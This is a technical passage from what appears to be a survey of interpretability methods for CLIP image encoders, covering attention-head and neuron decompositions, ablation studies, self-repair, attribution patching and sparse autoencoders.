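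This problem disappears when the model compares several captions for one picture, since it divides all their scores by the same length. Suppose a second caption has the embedding (0, 1). Its dot product with the image embedding is 0.8, higher than the first caption's 0.7. The second head adds 0.2 to the first caption's dot product and 0.5 to the second's, so it contributes −0.3 to the first minus the second. Removing the head makes the first caption's dot product higher, at 0.5 against 0.3, as that contribution predicts. The problem remains in image search, which compares one caption with many pictures, because the lengths differ.

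The example also leaves out later layers, which in a real model would respond to the loss of an earlier head.

### The last attention layers

To find which terms carry the information, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated groups of them and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They replaced only the direct effects with averages over the validation set, so later layers still received each component's real output. The models came from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, and were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of over two billion captioned images. Peng and colleagues later ran similar ablations on four OpenCLIP models. In the table, the 2023 columns are from Gandelsman and colleagues and the 2025 columns are from Peng and colleagues. B, L and H stand for "Base", "Large" and "Huge", and the number is the patch width in pixels.

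| Model | 2023: unaltered | 2023: MLPs ablated | 2025: unaltered | 2025: MLPs ablated | 2025: attention ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-32 | – | – | 65.63 | 64.52 | 0.18 |
| B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 68.58 | 67.73 | 0.13 |
| L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.01 | 73.22 | 0.05 |
| H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.40 | 75.36 | 0.03 |

Replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points in 2023 and by about 1 point in 2025. Replacing those of all the attention layers lowered it to about chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

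Gandelsman and colleagues also ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting with the first. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, when it collapsed. Most of those layers' contribution comes from the patches. When the researchers ablated both the MLPs and the heads' contributions from the class token's own position, accuracy was still 67.32%, 73.87% and 76.29% in the three models.

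In 2025, Peng and colleagues reported that mean-ablating the starting class token causes a loss of 0.3 to 0.7 points. This is odd because the token is the same for every picture, so replacing it with its average should change nothing. The loss must come either from the normalisation factor, which varies between pictures, or from a term other than the one they describe.

They also conclude that the MLPs mainly rescale features and add no new content. The ablation does not support this, because every MLP still fed the later attention layers. An MLP in layer 15 could be essential to what the heads in layer 22 contribute, even with almost no direct effect of its own. The next section covers neurons that act this way.

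Even the direct effects of MLPs matter more outside ImageNet. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) zero-ablated everything except the attention heads in OpenCLIP's "Large" model and tested it on ten other datasets. Accuracy fell from 70% to 62% on average, from 74% to 59% on SUN397 (scenes), and from 54% to 41% on MNIST (handwritten digits). Some of this loss may come from using zero as the reference state, because that also removes a component's average output, which can favour some captions over others.

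### Labelling heads with text

A head's contribution lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so captions can describe it. TextSpan, an algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues introduced, looks for a short list of descriptions that together account for as much as possible of the variation in a head's output. It works as follows:

1. Run many pictures through the model and collect the head's output for each. Embed a large pool of candidate descriptions, and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs.
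2. Take the dot product of every description with every output, and choose the description whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
3. Remove the chosen direction from all the outputs and from all the remaining descriptions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has the desired length.

Step 3 keeps the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four pictures are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "scarlet" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The variances are 4 for "red", 2.92 for "scarlet" and 1 for "round", so the algorithm chooses "red" first. Without step 3, it would choose "scarlet" next. Step 3 removes the "red" direction, which leaves "scarlet" at (0, 0.6) with a variance of 0.36, while "round" still has a variance of 1, so the algorithm chooses "round" second.

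Because the criterion is variation, the labels describe what makes a head's output differ between pictures, not the average vector that the head adds to every picture.

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of the L-14 model, using 3,498 sentences they generated with ChatGPT. For many heads, the sentences that TextSpan selected shared an obvious theme. The table shows some of these heads, with layers numbered from 0 to 23.

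| Head | Theme | Some of its descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Places | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 22, head 7 | Seasons | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
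| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 21, head 4 | Unclear | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "Dramatic skies" |

The pictures whose outputs from a head best match that head's top description usually show the property described. Comparing pictures by the output of one head also makes it possible to search by property. For example, with a colour head, searching with a picture of a black-and-white object returns other black-and-white objects, and with the counting head, a picture of two things returns other pictures of two things.

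A further test replaced each head's output with its projection onto its own list of descriptions and mean-ablated every other term in the embedding. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the unaltered model. Gandelsman and colleagues present this as a reduction from 768 dimensions to 60. But each head works internally with only 64 numbers per position, so its output varies in about 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions of any kind would cover most of them. The comparison between pools is more informative. The ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

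The lists are also tidy partly because of how the pool was built. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences on the themes they had found, such as colours and letters. A head that responds to writing is more likely to get a list made up entirely of letters if the pool has sentences for many different letters. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a head without a theme may have no coherent role, that the pool may have no words for its role, or that its role may appear only in combination with other heads.

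Researchers still use the decomposition in its original form. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies it to all 384 heads of the L-14 model. A later section covers removing heads to correct a model's errors.

### How much of a head a label covers

A label such as "letters" is most useful if a head's output varies mainly along one direction. Basile and colleagues tested whether it does with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They ran 80,000 ImageNet pictures through OpenCLIP's "Large" model. In the first layer, the leading direction accounted for half of the variance in a head's output, on average. In the last layer, the leading direction accounted for 9%, and covering 99% took about 60 directions.

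An estimate that allows for curved surfaces put the dimension of the last layer's heads at only about 19. The outputs of late heads therefore seem to lie on a curved surface, which straight directions like TextSpan's describe inefficiently. Basile and colleagues prove that TextSpan is the same as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method from 2006, except for TextSpan's selection rule and its filtering of the pool.

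They then chose five descriptions for the leading direction alone and compared them with TextSpan's five for the whole head. For the letters head, the two lists were almost the same. Their similarity was 4.9 standard deviations from the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool. For head 8 in layer 20, which Basile and colleagues call "scenery", the figure was 0.02. The number of directions that a head's role depends on therefore varies from one to many.

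*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues, like Gandelsman and colleagues, report letter-reading heads in late layers. The two findings are not independent, because both come from OpenCLIP's "Large" model and the same pool of sentences.

Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal directions on ImageNet with those on 13 other datasets, including one of random noise. Early heads varied along nearly the same directions on all of them. Late heads differed much more, with exceptions that made sense. For example, the counting head stood out on both MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

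A small share of the heads can match the whole model's accuracy on many tasks. Basile and colleagues zero-ablated everything except the 5% of heads whose outputs correlated best with the full embedding, a selection that requires no labels. Average accuracy over the ten datasets was 71%, compared with 70% for the unaltered model and 33% for a random 5% of heads. Accuracy rose from 54% to 74% on MNIST's digits but fell from 74% to 70% on SUN397.

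ResiDual, the method that gives the paper its name, takes this further by multiplying each principal direction of each component's output by a learned weight:

new output = Φ⁻¹ diag(λ) Φ (output − mean)

Here Φ converts the output into its principal directions and λ holds the weights. After training on labelled pictures, the "Large" OpenCLIP model averaged 92% with 43,000 learned weights, while a linear map applied to the final embedding averaged 91% with 590,000. The biggest difference was on SVHN, where they scored 86% and 75% respectively, which suggests that some information about digits is present in individual components but hard to recover from their sum. The learned weights show which directions would be useful for a task, but not how much the original model relied on those directions.

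### Labelling heads from their weights

TextSpan's labels depend on the images it is given. If ImageNet contained no writing, TextSpan might label a head that responds to letters as something else. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence with SITH, which derives labels from a head's matrix W without running any images.

Singular value decomposition rewrites W as a sum of simple parts:

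W = Σⱼ σⱼ wⱼ rⱼᵀ

Each part has a reading direction rⱼ, a writing direction wⱼ and a strength σⱼ. If the state of a position is z, the part adds σⱼ(rⱼ · z) along wⱼ. A head in the L-14 model has 64 parts, so SITH can give it 64 separate labels.

To label a part, Gentile and colleagues map wⱼ into the embedding space and approximate it by a sum of a few concept embeddings with positive weights. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday terms. The algorithm adds them one at a time, each time choosing the concept g with the highest value of

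(e · g) + λ × (average similarity of g to the concepts already chosen)

where e is what the earlier choices have left unexplained. With λ at zero, the algorithm seeks only the best reconstruction, and the lists tend to be incoherent. A larger λ gives more coherent lists that reconstruct the direction less exactly.

SITH and TextSpan give similar descriptions of some heads. For head 7 in layer 22, which TextSpan labels with seasons, SITH describes the strongest direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 in layer 20, TextSpan's list includes pictures with two, three and five subjects, and SITH describes the strongest direction with "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos". TextSpan uses pictures and SITH uses only weights, so this agreement is better evidence for the labels than either list alone, although both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder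 for the words.

Gentile and colleagues also replaced the writing directions in the last layer with their reconstructions from concepts, and zero-shot accuracy barely changed on several datasets. The reconstructions were not exact, even with 50 concepts per direction. The researchers suspect that the missing part has no meaning that words could express.

A head's weights show what it can write, but the amount it adds for a given picture also depends on the attention weights and on how far the positions' states point along rⱼ. A part with a large σⱼ may therefore contribute little. When a state points away from rⱼ, the head adds a negative multiple of wⱼ, and a list of concepts for wⱼ does not describe what that negative multiple means.

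### Other vision transformers

Many vision transformers have no text encoder, and some have a more complicated structure than CLIP's. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to five of them: DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT.

With their RepDecompose algorithm, researchers don't have to derive the sum by hand for each model design. The algorithm starts from the final representation and works backwards through the operations that produced it. It follows both branches of an addition, and keeps the terms separate where the model sums over heads or positions. It applies every other linear operation to each piece separately, which is valid because f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for a linear f. It stops at a nonlinear operation and keeps the result as one piece. It treats layer normalisation as linear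 by fixing σ, as Gandelsman and colleagues do. In SigLIP, it would stop at the MLP in the attention-pooling head and return that MLP's output as one piece.

A second algorithm, CompAlign, maps the pieces into CLIP's embedding space so that CLIP's text encoder can label them. It learns a linear map for each component so that an image's mapped pieces add up to a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as CLIP's embedding of that image. Unconstrained maps could shrink a component's main signal and inflate a minor one. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the maps preserve the order of sizes, within and between components, only if each is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant they all share. CompAlign therefore penalises maps that depart from this form.

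The translation loses a good deal. Because DeiT has its own ImageNet classifier, its components could be labeled with ten classes each, both directly and through CLIP. Only 18.5% of the labels matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with one shared map for all components. Some of the mismatched labels were close, but a label for a single DeiT component is less reliable than one for a CLIP head.

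Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that roles are spread over many components, especially in the models trained on ImageNet. They therefore score every pairing of a component with a feature, such as colour or pattern, rather than assigning each component one role. The score is the correlation, across pictures, between the component's contribution to the feature and the amount of that feature in the whole representation. Image searches using sums of high-scoring components returned the expected kinds of images. Given a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components of a model retrieved leopards, and the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. These searches compared vectors in the model's own space, so the translation into CLIP's space can't have created the specialisation.

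Direct effects are concentrated in the last few layers of some vision transformers but not others. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated layers one after another, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy dropped to zero after a few layers. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were ablated, and MaxViT lost very little accuracy when its last four were ablated. These four models were all trained on ImageNet, with or without labels, and Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that such training stores useful features redundantly across layers. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so training on pictures with text can't be the only cause of the late concentration in CLIP.

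## Neurons that act through later layers

CLIP's MLPs contain tens of thousands of neurons, but hardly any of them matter by the two simplest measures, direct effect and total effect. A neuron's direct effect is nearly the same for every image, so mean-ablating the direct effects of all the MLPs reduced accuracy only slightly. A single neuron's total effect is small because other neurons carry the same information.

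A neuron can still affect the embedding by writing to the patch positions, which late attention heads then read. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues isolated this indirect contribution and called it the neuron's second-order effect.

### From activation to embedding

A neuron with output vector w and activation pᵢ at position i adds pᵢw to the state of that position. A head in a later layer adds Σᵢ αᵢ W zᵢ to the class token, where zᵢ is the state of position i. Since pᵢw is one of the terms in zᵢ, the neuron's part of the head's output is Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ W w. Multiplying by P and summing over all heads in all later layers gives the second-order effect:

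φ = Σ_heads (Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ) · (P W w)

The first factor is the neuron's activation, averaged over positions using the head's attention weights. This is a number that changes from picture to picture. The second factor is a vector that depends only on the model's weights.

Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on a patch that shows a wheel and 0 everywhere else. One later head has an attention weight of 0.5 on this patch and the fixed vector (0.3, 0). Another has a weight of 0.1 and the fixed vector (0, 0.5). The neuron's second-order effect is then (0.6, 0.2). If the two attention weights were swapped in another picture, it would be (0.12, 1). The neuron can push the embedding only along one line through any single head, but the same activation can push it in different directions overall, depending on how much each head attends to the patch.

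Gandelsman and colleagues treat layer normalisation as they did for heads, except that they divide the constant remainder among the neurons. The formula for φ leaves out every other route from a neuron to the embedding, such as the neuron changing where later heads attend, activating later neurons, or its output passing through two heads in succession.

### Late, selective and nearly one-dimensional

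Gandelsman and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B-32, whose 12 layers they number from 0. One layer at a time, they replaced the second-order effects of all 3,072 neurons with their averages over about 5,000 pictures (mean ablation) and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers that write most of the embedding.

Each neuron has a significant effect on only a small share of pictures, under 2% by the researchers' estimate. They ranked the pictures for each neuron by the length of φ. Ablating the neuron's effect on all but the highest-ranked pictures hardly changed accuracy, while ablating it on just the top 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Averaging a neuron's effect over the whole dataset would therefore hide it almost completely.

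They also found that one direction per neuron is enough for classification. For each neuron, they took the leading principal direction of φ over the pictures where φ was largest, and replaced φ with a multiple of that direction plus the neuron's average effect. Doing this for a whole layer at once barely changed accuracy at choosing among 1,000 classes, perhaps because the errors of thousands of neurons partly cancel. But in layer 9 the leading direction explains only 48% of the variance in φ, so the approximation leaves out about half of what an individual neuron does.

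In a larger CLIP model, an L-14 trained on LAION data, the biggest drop from ablating a layer was smaller and the important neurons were spread over more layers, but the other findings held.

### The gap at layer 9

Gandelsman and colleagues compared second-order effects with total effects at layer 9. They ablated the total effects by replacing the neurons' activations with averages and letting layers 10 and 11 recompute.

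| What they mean-ablated in layer 9 | Accuracy afterwards | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Total effects | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The second-order ablation removes fewer paths but does far more damage. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that when later layers can compensate for an ablation, this self-repair hides the neurons' role.

That explains why the two numbers differ, but the second isn't necessarily more accurate. In the three-component model used earlier to define ablation, deleting A does twice as much damage when C is frozen, because C keeps offsetting a signal that has been removed. Freezing CLIP's later layers could have the same effect. Any correction they had made to layer 9's output would stay in the embedding after that output was removed, lowering accuracy further.

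The 29.6% figure therefore measures how much the classification relies on what layer 9's neurons send through attention, given everything else that the model computed for the intact picture. The 52.3% figure measures how well the model performs without those neurons, which is what someone planning to prune layer 9 needs to know. Someone who wants to know what information the neurons supply has more reason to look at second-order effects, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how important the neurons are to the working model.

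### Backups or counterweights

Most of what researchers know about self-repair comes from language models. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted word, and late MLPs that had been lowering that word's score lowered it less. For ablations of middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the word's score. The model had trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the reason it tolerates missing parts.

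Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single heads as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across several families of language models, they found that self-repair was partial on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

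Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. This amplification probably explains little of the gap at layer 9, because multiplying the embedding by a single factor doesn't change which class scores highest. Normalisation at the input to layers 10 and 11 could still contribute.

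In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components mostly don't react to damage, although the term "self-repair" suggests they do. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They turned this signal down in steps instead of deleting it, going from its normal value to the value it has for the opposite statement. At each step they measured the contributions of 81 later units.

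The units' contributions changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal is lost would contribute nothing new at first and then jump. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at intermediate settings with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights, which push against the signal in the intact model and push less as it fades. C in the three-component model is a counterweight.

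*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also found that adjacent layers in language models oppose each other when nothing is ablated, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their outputs. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose units whose output vectors favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to other units may not hold elsewhere. But if CLIP's last layers contain counterweights, the second-order ablation at layer 9 removes the signal and leaves the counterweights that oppose it in place.

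### Evidence from vision transformers

*Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that vision transformers' ImageNet accuracy stays stable when up to half of the patches or attention weights are missing. A model can have this redundancy even if its remaining components don't respond to the loss. If ten neurons each add 1 to the correct class's score, and that class leads by 5, removing one neuron changes no prediction even though the other nine behave as before.

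*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing one attention head from a CLIP "Base" image encoder can improve mean recall in image retrieval by up to 1.2%. Some heads therefore push the intact model away from the right answer. They could offset the effects of other heads, or they could be unhelpful for that task.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested a different explanation for the damage that ablation does. Replacing a block's output with its average removes information, but it also shifts the residual stream, and the network may be sensitive to any shift of that size at that point. For each mean-ablation, they ran a control that made the same change with its channels shuffled. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, the real ablation lowered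 accuracy by 1.4 points and the control lowered it by 10.1. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of three models that combine attention with blocks that scan the patches in sequence, the ablation and the control did almost the same damage for most blocks.

Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T at once led to a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. A shuffled control that kept the blocks' changes aligned with one another led to a loss of 7.8 points, or 2.5 times the sum of its separate losses. The blocks evidently make up for one another's absence in a way that depends on what they compute. Kousar and Zia ran the group test only on MambaVision, and it does not show whether the blocks change their behavior when others are removed or duplicate one another all along. Testing this in CLIP would require recording each later layer's contribution before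 and after an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did in a language model. A shuffled control would also be useful at layer 9, where the two ablations may disturb the embedding by different amounts.

### Neurons in words

Words can describe a neuron's leading direction, just as they can a head's output. Gandelsman and colleagues approximate each direction r as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

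r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

The algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, adds one text at a time, choosing the one that best matches what is still unexplained and then refitting all the weights. The candidate texts were either the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or about 28,000 picture descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. Replacing each neuron's direction with a sum of 128 texts left accuracy close to its original level. Descriptions worked better than single words when the sums had few texts, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts grew.

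As with TextSpan's longer lists, this accuracy is weak evidence that the words are right, because 128 vectors chosen from thousands can fit many directions in a 512-dimensional space. The pictures on which a neuron has its largest effects are a better check. They generally match the words with the largest weights. For neuron 4 in layer 9, these words include "snowy" and "frost". For neuron 2914, they include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and its top pictures show both boats and cars.

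Many neurons mix concepts in this way, and some of those concepts are unrelated. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate the concepts. If a neuron writes towards both "ship" and "car", pictures of one should sometimes push CLIP towards the other.

Gandelsman and colleagues used this prediction to fool CLIP. To make it mistake a dog for a deer, they found the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the difference between the two class embeddings. They collected the words that contributed most to those neurons' directions and removed synonyms of "deer". A language model then wrote descriptions of scenes with a dog, using as many of the words as possible, and an image generator drew the scenes. The researchers discarded pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100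 that fooled CLIP for each of four word sources.

| Mistake | Second-order effects | Total effects | Words closest to the class difference | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird as frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship as automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship as truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse as automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

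This is better evidence for second-order effects than the drop at layer 9, because CLIP processes these pictures with nothing frozen or removed. The success rates are low, though, and for some pairs the margin is small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison also favors second-order effects because it reduces each neuron to one direction, which captures much more of a second-order effect than of a total effect.

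### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet encoders

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as their image encoder. A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but it then sets all negative values to zero, so the embedding does not split into a sum over layers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore analyses only the last convolutional block and the attention pooling that follows it. The pooling step averages the features at all positions into a class token, which then attends to the positions through several heads to produce the embedding.

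A neuron here is one channel of the last block. Its activation pᵢ at position i, including a learned position term, reaches the embedding through every head:

v = Σ_neurons Σ_heads (Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ) · u

where u is a fixed vector for each pair of a neuron and a head. OpenAI's RN50x16 model has 48 heads and about 147,000 such pairs. Bu and Gandelsman replaced the contributions of pairs or whole neurons with approximations that used only a few directions each, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

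| Approximation | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

The formula guarantees the perfect match for pairs that Bu and Gandelsman present as a finding, since a pair's contribution is always a number times the same vector u. The rows for neurons are informative because they show that a neuron's effect differs noticeably from head to head, so a single description of the neuron leaves out some of that variation.

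Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs and mean-ablating the rest reduced accuracy by only about 5%, although 20% is still almost 30,000 pairs. When only the strongest 10% of components were kept, accuracy was nearly 38 points higher with pairs than with whole neurons.

Bu and Gandelsman also mean-ablated the neurons' activations themselves, which lets the attention weights change in response. Accuracy was even lower, whereas at layer 9 of the vision transformer, letting the rest of the model respond had raised accuracy. This difference fits the view that later layers compensate for the ablation, because in the ResNet only the pooling step follows the ablated neurons. The evidence is only suggestive, since the experiments used different models and ablated different sets of neurons.

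Some pairs seem to pick out a narrower concept than their neuron, though many still mix unrelated concepts. Neuron 624 has its largest effects on pictures of butterflies, while its effects through head 21 are largest on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. The word decomposition doesn't show this, since the pair's top words are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies". Bu and Gandelsman found such cases by having ChatGPT compare the top pictures and then checking a handful of pairs for each of six neurons.

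The pairs can nevertheless track a concept across a dataset. In photographs of cars from different years, the share of the embedding that came from the five pairs closest to "yellow" correlated with the presence of yellow cars at 0.85 on average, and the figure for "convertible" was 0.71. Marking out objects in a picture took far more pairs. On the PASCAL Context dataset, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 26.2% with 20,000 pairs per class and 20.0% with 100, so a class is not confined to a few pairs.

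The method does not cover the earlier blocks of the ResNet, where most of the computation takes place. It also does not apply directly to SigLIP, because SigLIP's attention-pooling head contains an MLP.

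## Estimating what would happen if a component were removed

Writing the embedding as a sum leaves out some of the ways a component affects the output. Changing a component and rerunning the rest of the model captures all of them and works on any network, including SigLIP. But this takes one run per component, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the results with fewer runs.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

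Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a second input, then recomputes the later layers. It is the same operation as resample ablation, but the two inputs usually form a matched pair, such as a photograph of a dog and the same photograph with the dog painted out. The resulting change in the output is the component's total effect relative to the second input.

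In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the language model Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each of 1,024 text positions as a separate component. Counted the same way, CLIP's "Large" image encoder has about 25 million per picture, and patching each one requires its own forward pass.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient. If a is a component's activation, a′ its replacement and y the output, then

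y(a′) − y(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

This takes two forward passes, to get a and a′, and one backward pass, to get the gradients. If a′ is zero, the second picture is unnecessary, and the formula predicts that removing the component will lower the output by about a · ∂y/∂a. This score is called activation times gradient. When Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated single filters in 2018, it was the score that came closest to the real effects.

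Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the estimate, then patch only the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. Patching reveals which of these components the estimate overrates, but it can't recover important components that the estimate ranks near the bottom, so the researchers aim to reduce that second kind of error.

### Saturation and cancellation

Such misses often come from attention. When one position's attention score varies and the others stay fixed, its attention weight follows the logistic curve σ, which is nearly flat at both ends. If a patch lowers the score from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

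The same thing happens at the other end of the curve, where the attention weight is small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is about 6 for a weight of 0.0025. The gradient at the starting point gives almost no sign of this later increase.

Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all components together, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

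Gradient estimates can also miss important components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an effect of −9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1 instead of 1. This problem would be common in CLIP if its later layers contain components that offset the effects of earlier ones, like those Ahmad and colleagues found in language models.

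To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that produces the −9 brings the estimate back to 10, so the component no longer looks negligible.

### How large the errors are

In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for connections between components of a language model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large.

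Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for individual components in five families of language models. On the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects, depending on the model and task. They trace most of it to the response of later layers, using the next term of the Taylor expansion:

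y(a + δ) − y(a) = δ · ∂y/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. H depends on everything between the component and the output. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimate made it far worse.

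One extra backward pass gives δᵀHδ without computing all of H. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into several steps and correct each one. The table shows their errors, in percent, on two kinds of task: choosing which of two names completes a sentence, and completing a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
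|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The correction works well in the first two rows. In the third, a single step overshoots and doubles the error, and in the fourth nothing helps much. Integrated gradients is about as accurate as the five-step correction in these rows, but Zhang and Wang estimate that it would have taken 25 days per Llama task on one graphics processor. The correction also does little for saturated attention. In the example where a score falls from 6 to −2, it raises the predicted drop only from 0.02 to 0.10.

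The ratio of the correction to the original estimate can help identify inaccurate estimates. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

Estimated effects can match real effects closely in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5. Anyone using attribution patching on an image-text encoder therefore needs to check the estimates by actually patching some of that encoder's components, including some that the estimates rank low.

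### Sparse autoencoders

An accurate estimate of the effect of removing a neuron is of limited use if the neuron responds to both yachts and convertibles. Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with a larger set of features, in the hope that each will represent a single concept.

A layer can store more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts' directions overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents boats as (1, 0), cars as (−0.5, 0.87) and snow as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number rises for boats and falls for cars and snow, so it has no single meaning. Three features, one per direction, would separate the concepts. This works only if few of the concepts occur together, because a picture with equal amounts of all three would give (0, 0).

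A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. It takes a state x and rewrites it as

x = Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + b + e

where dⱼ is the fixed direction of feature j, aⱼ is its activation, b is a constant and e is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training makes e small while allowing only a few non-zero activations at a time. A common way to enforce the limit is to keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

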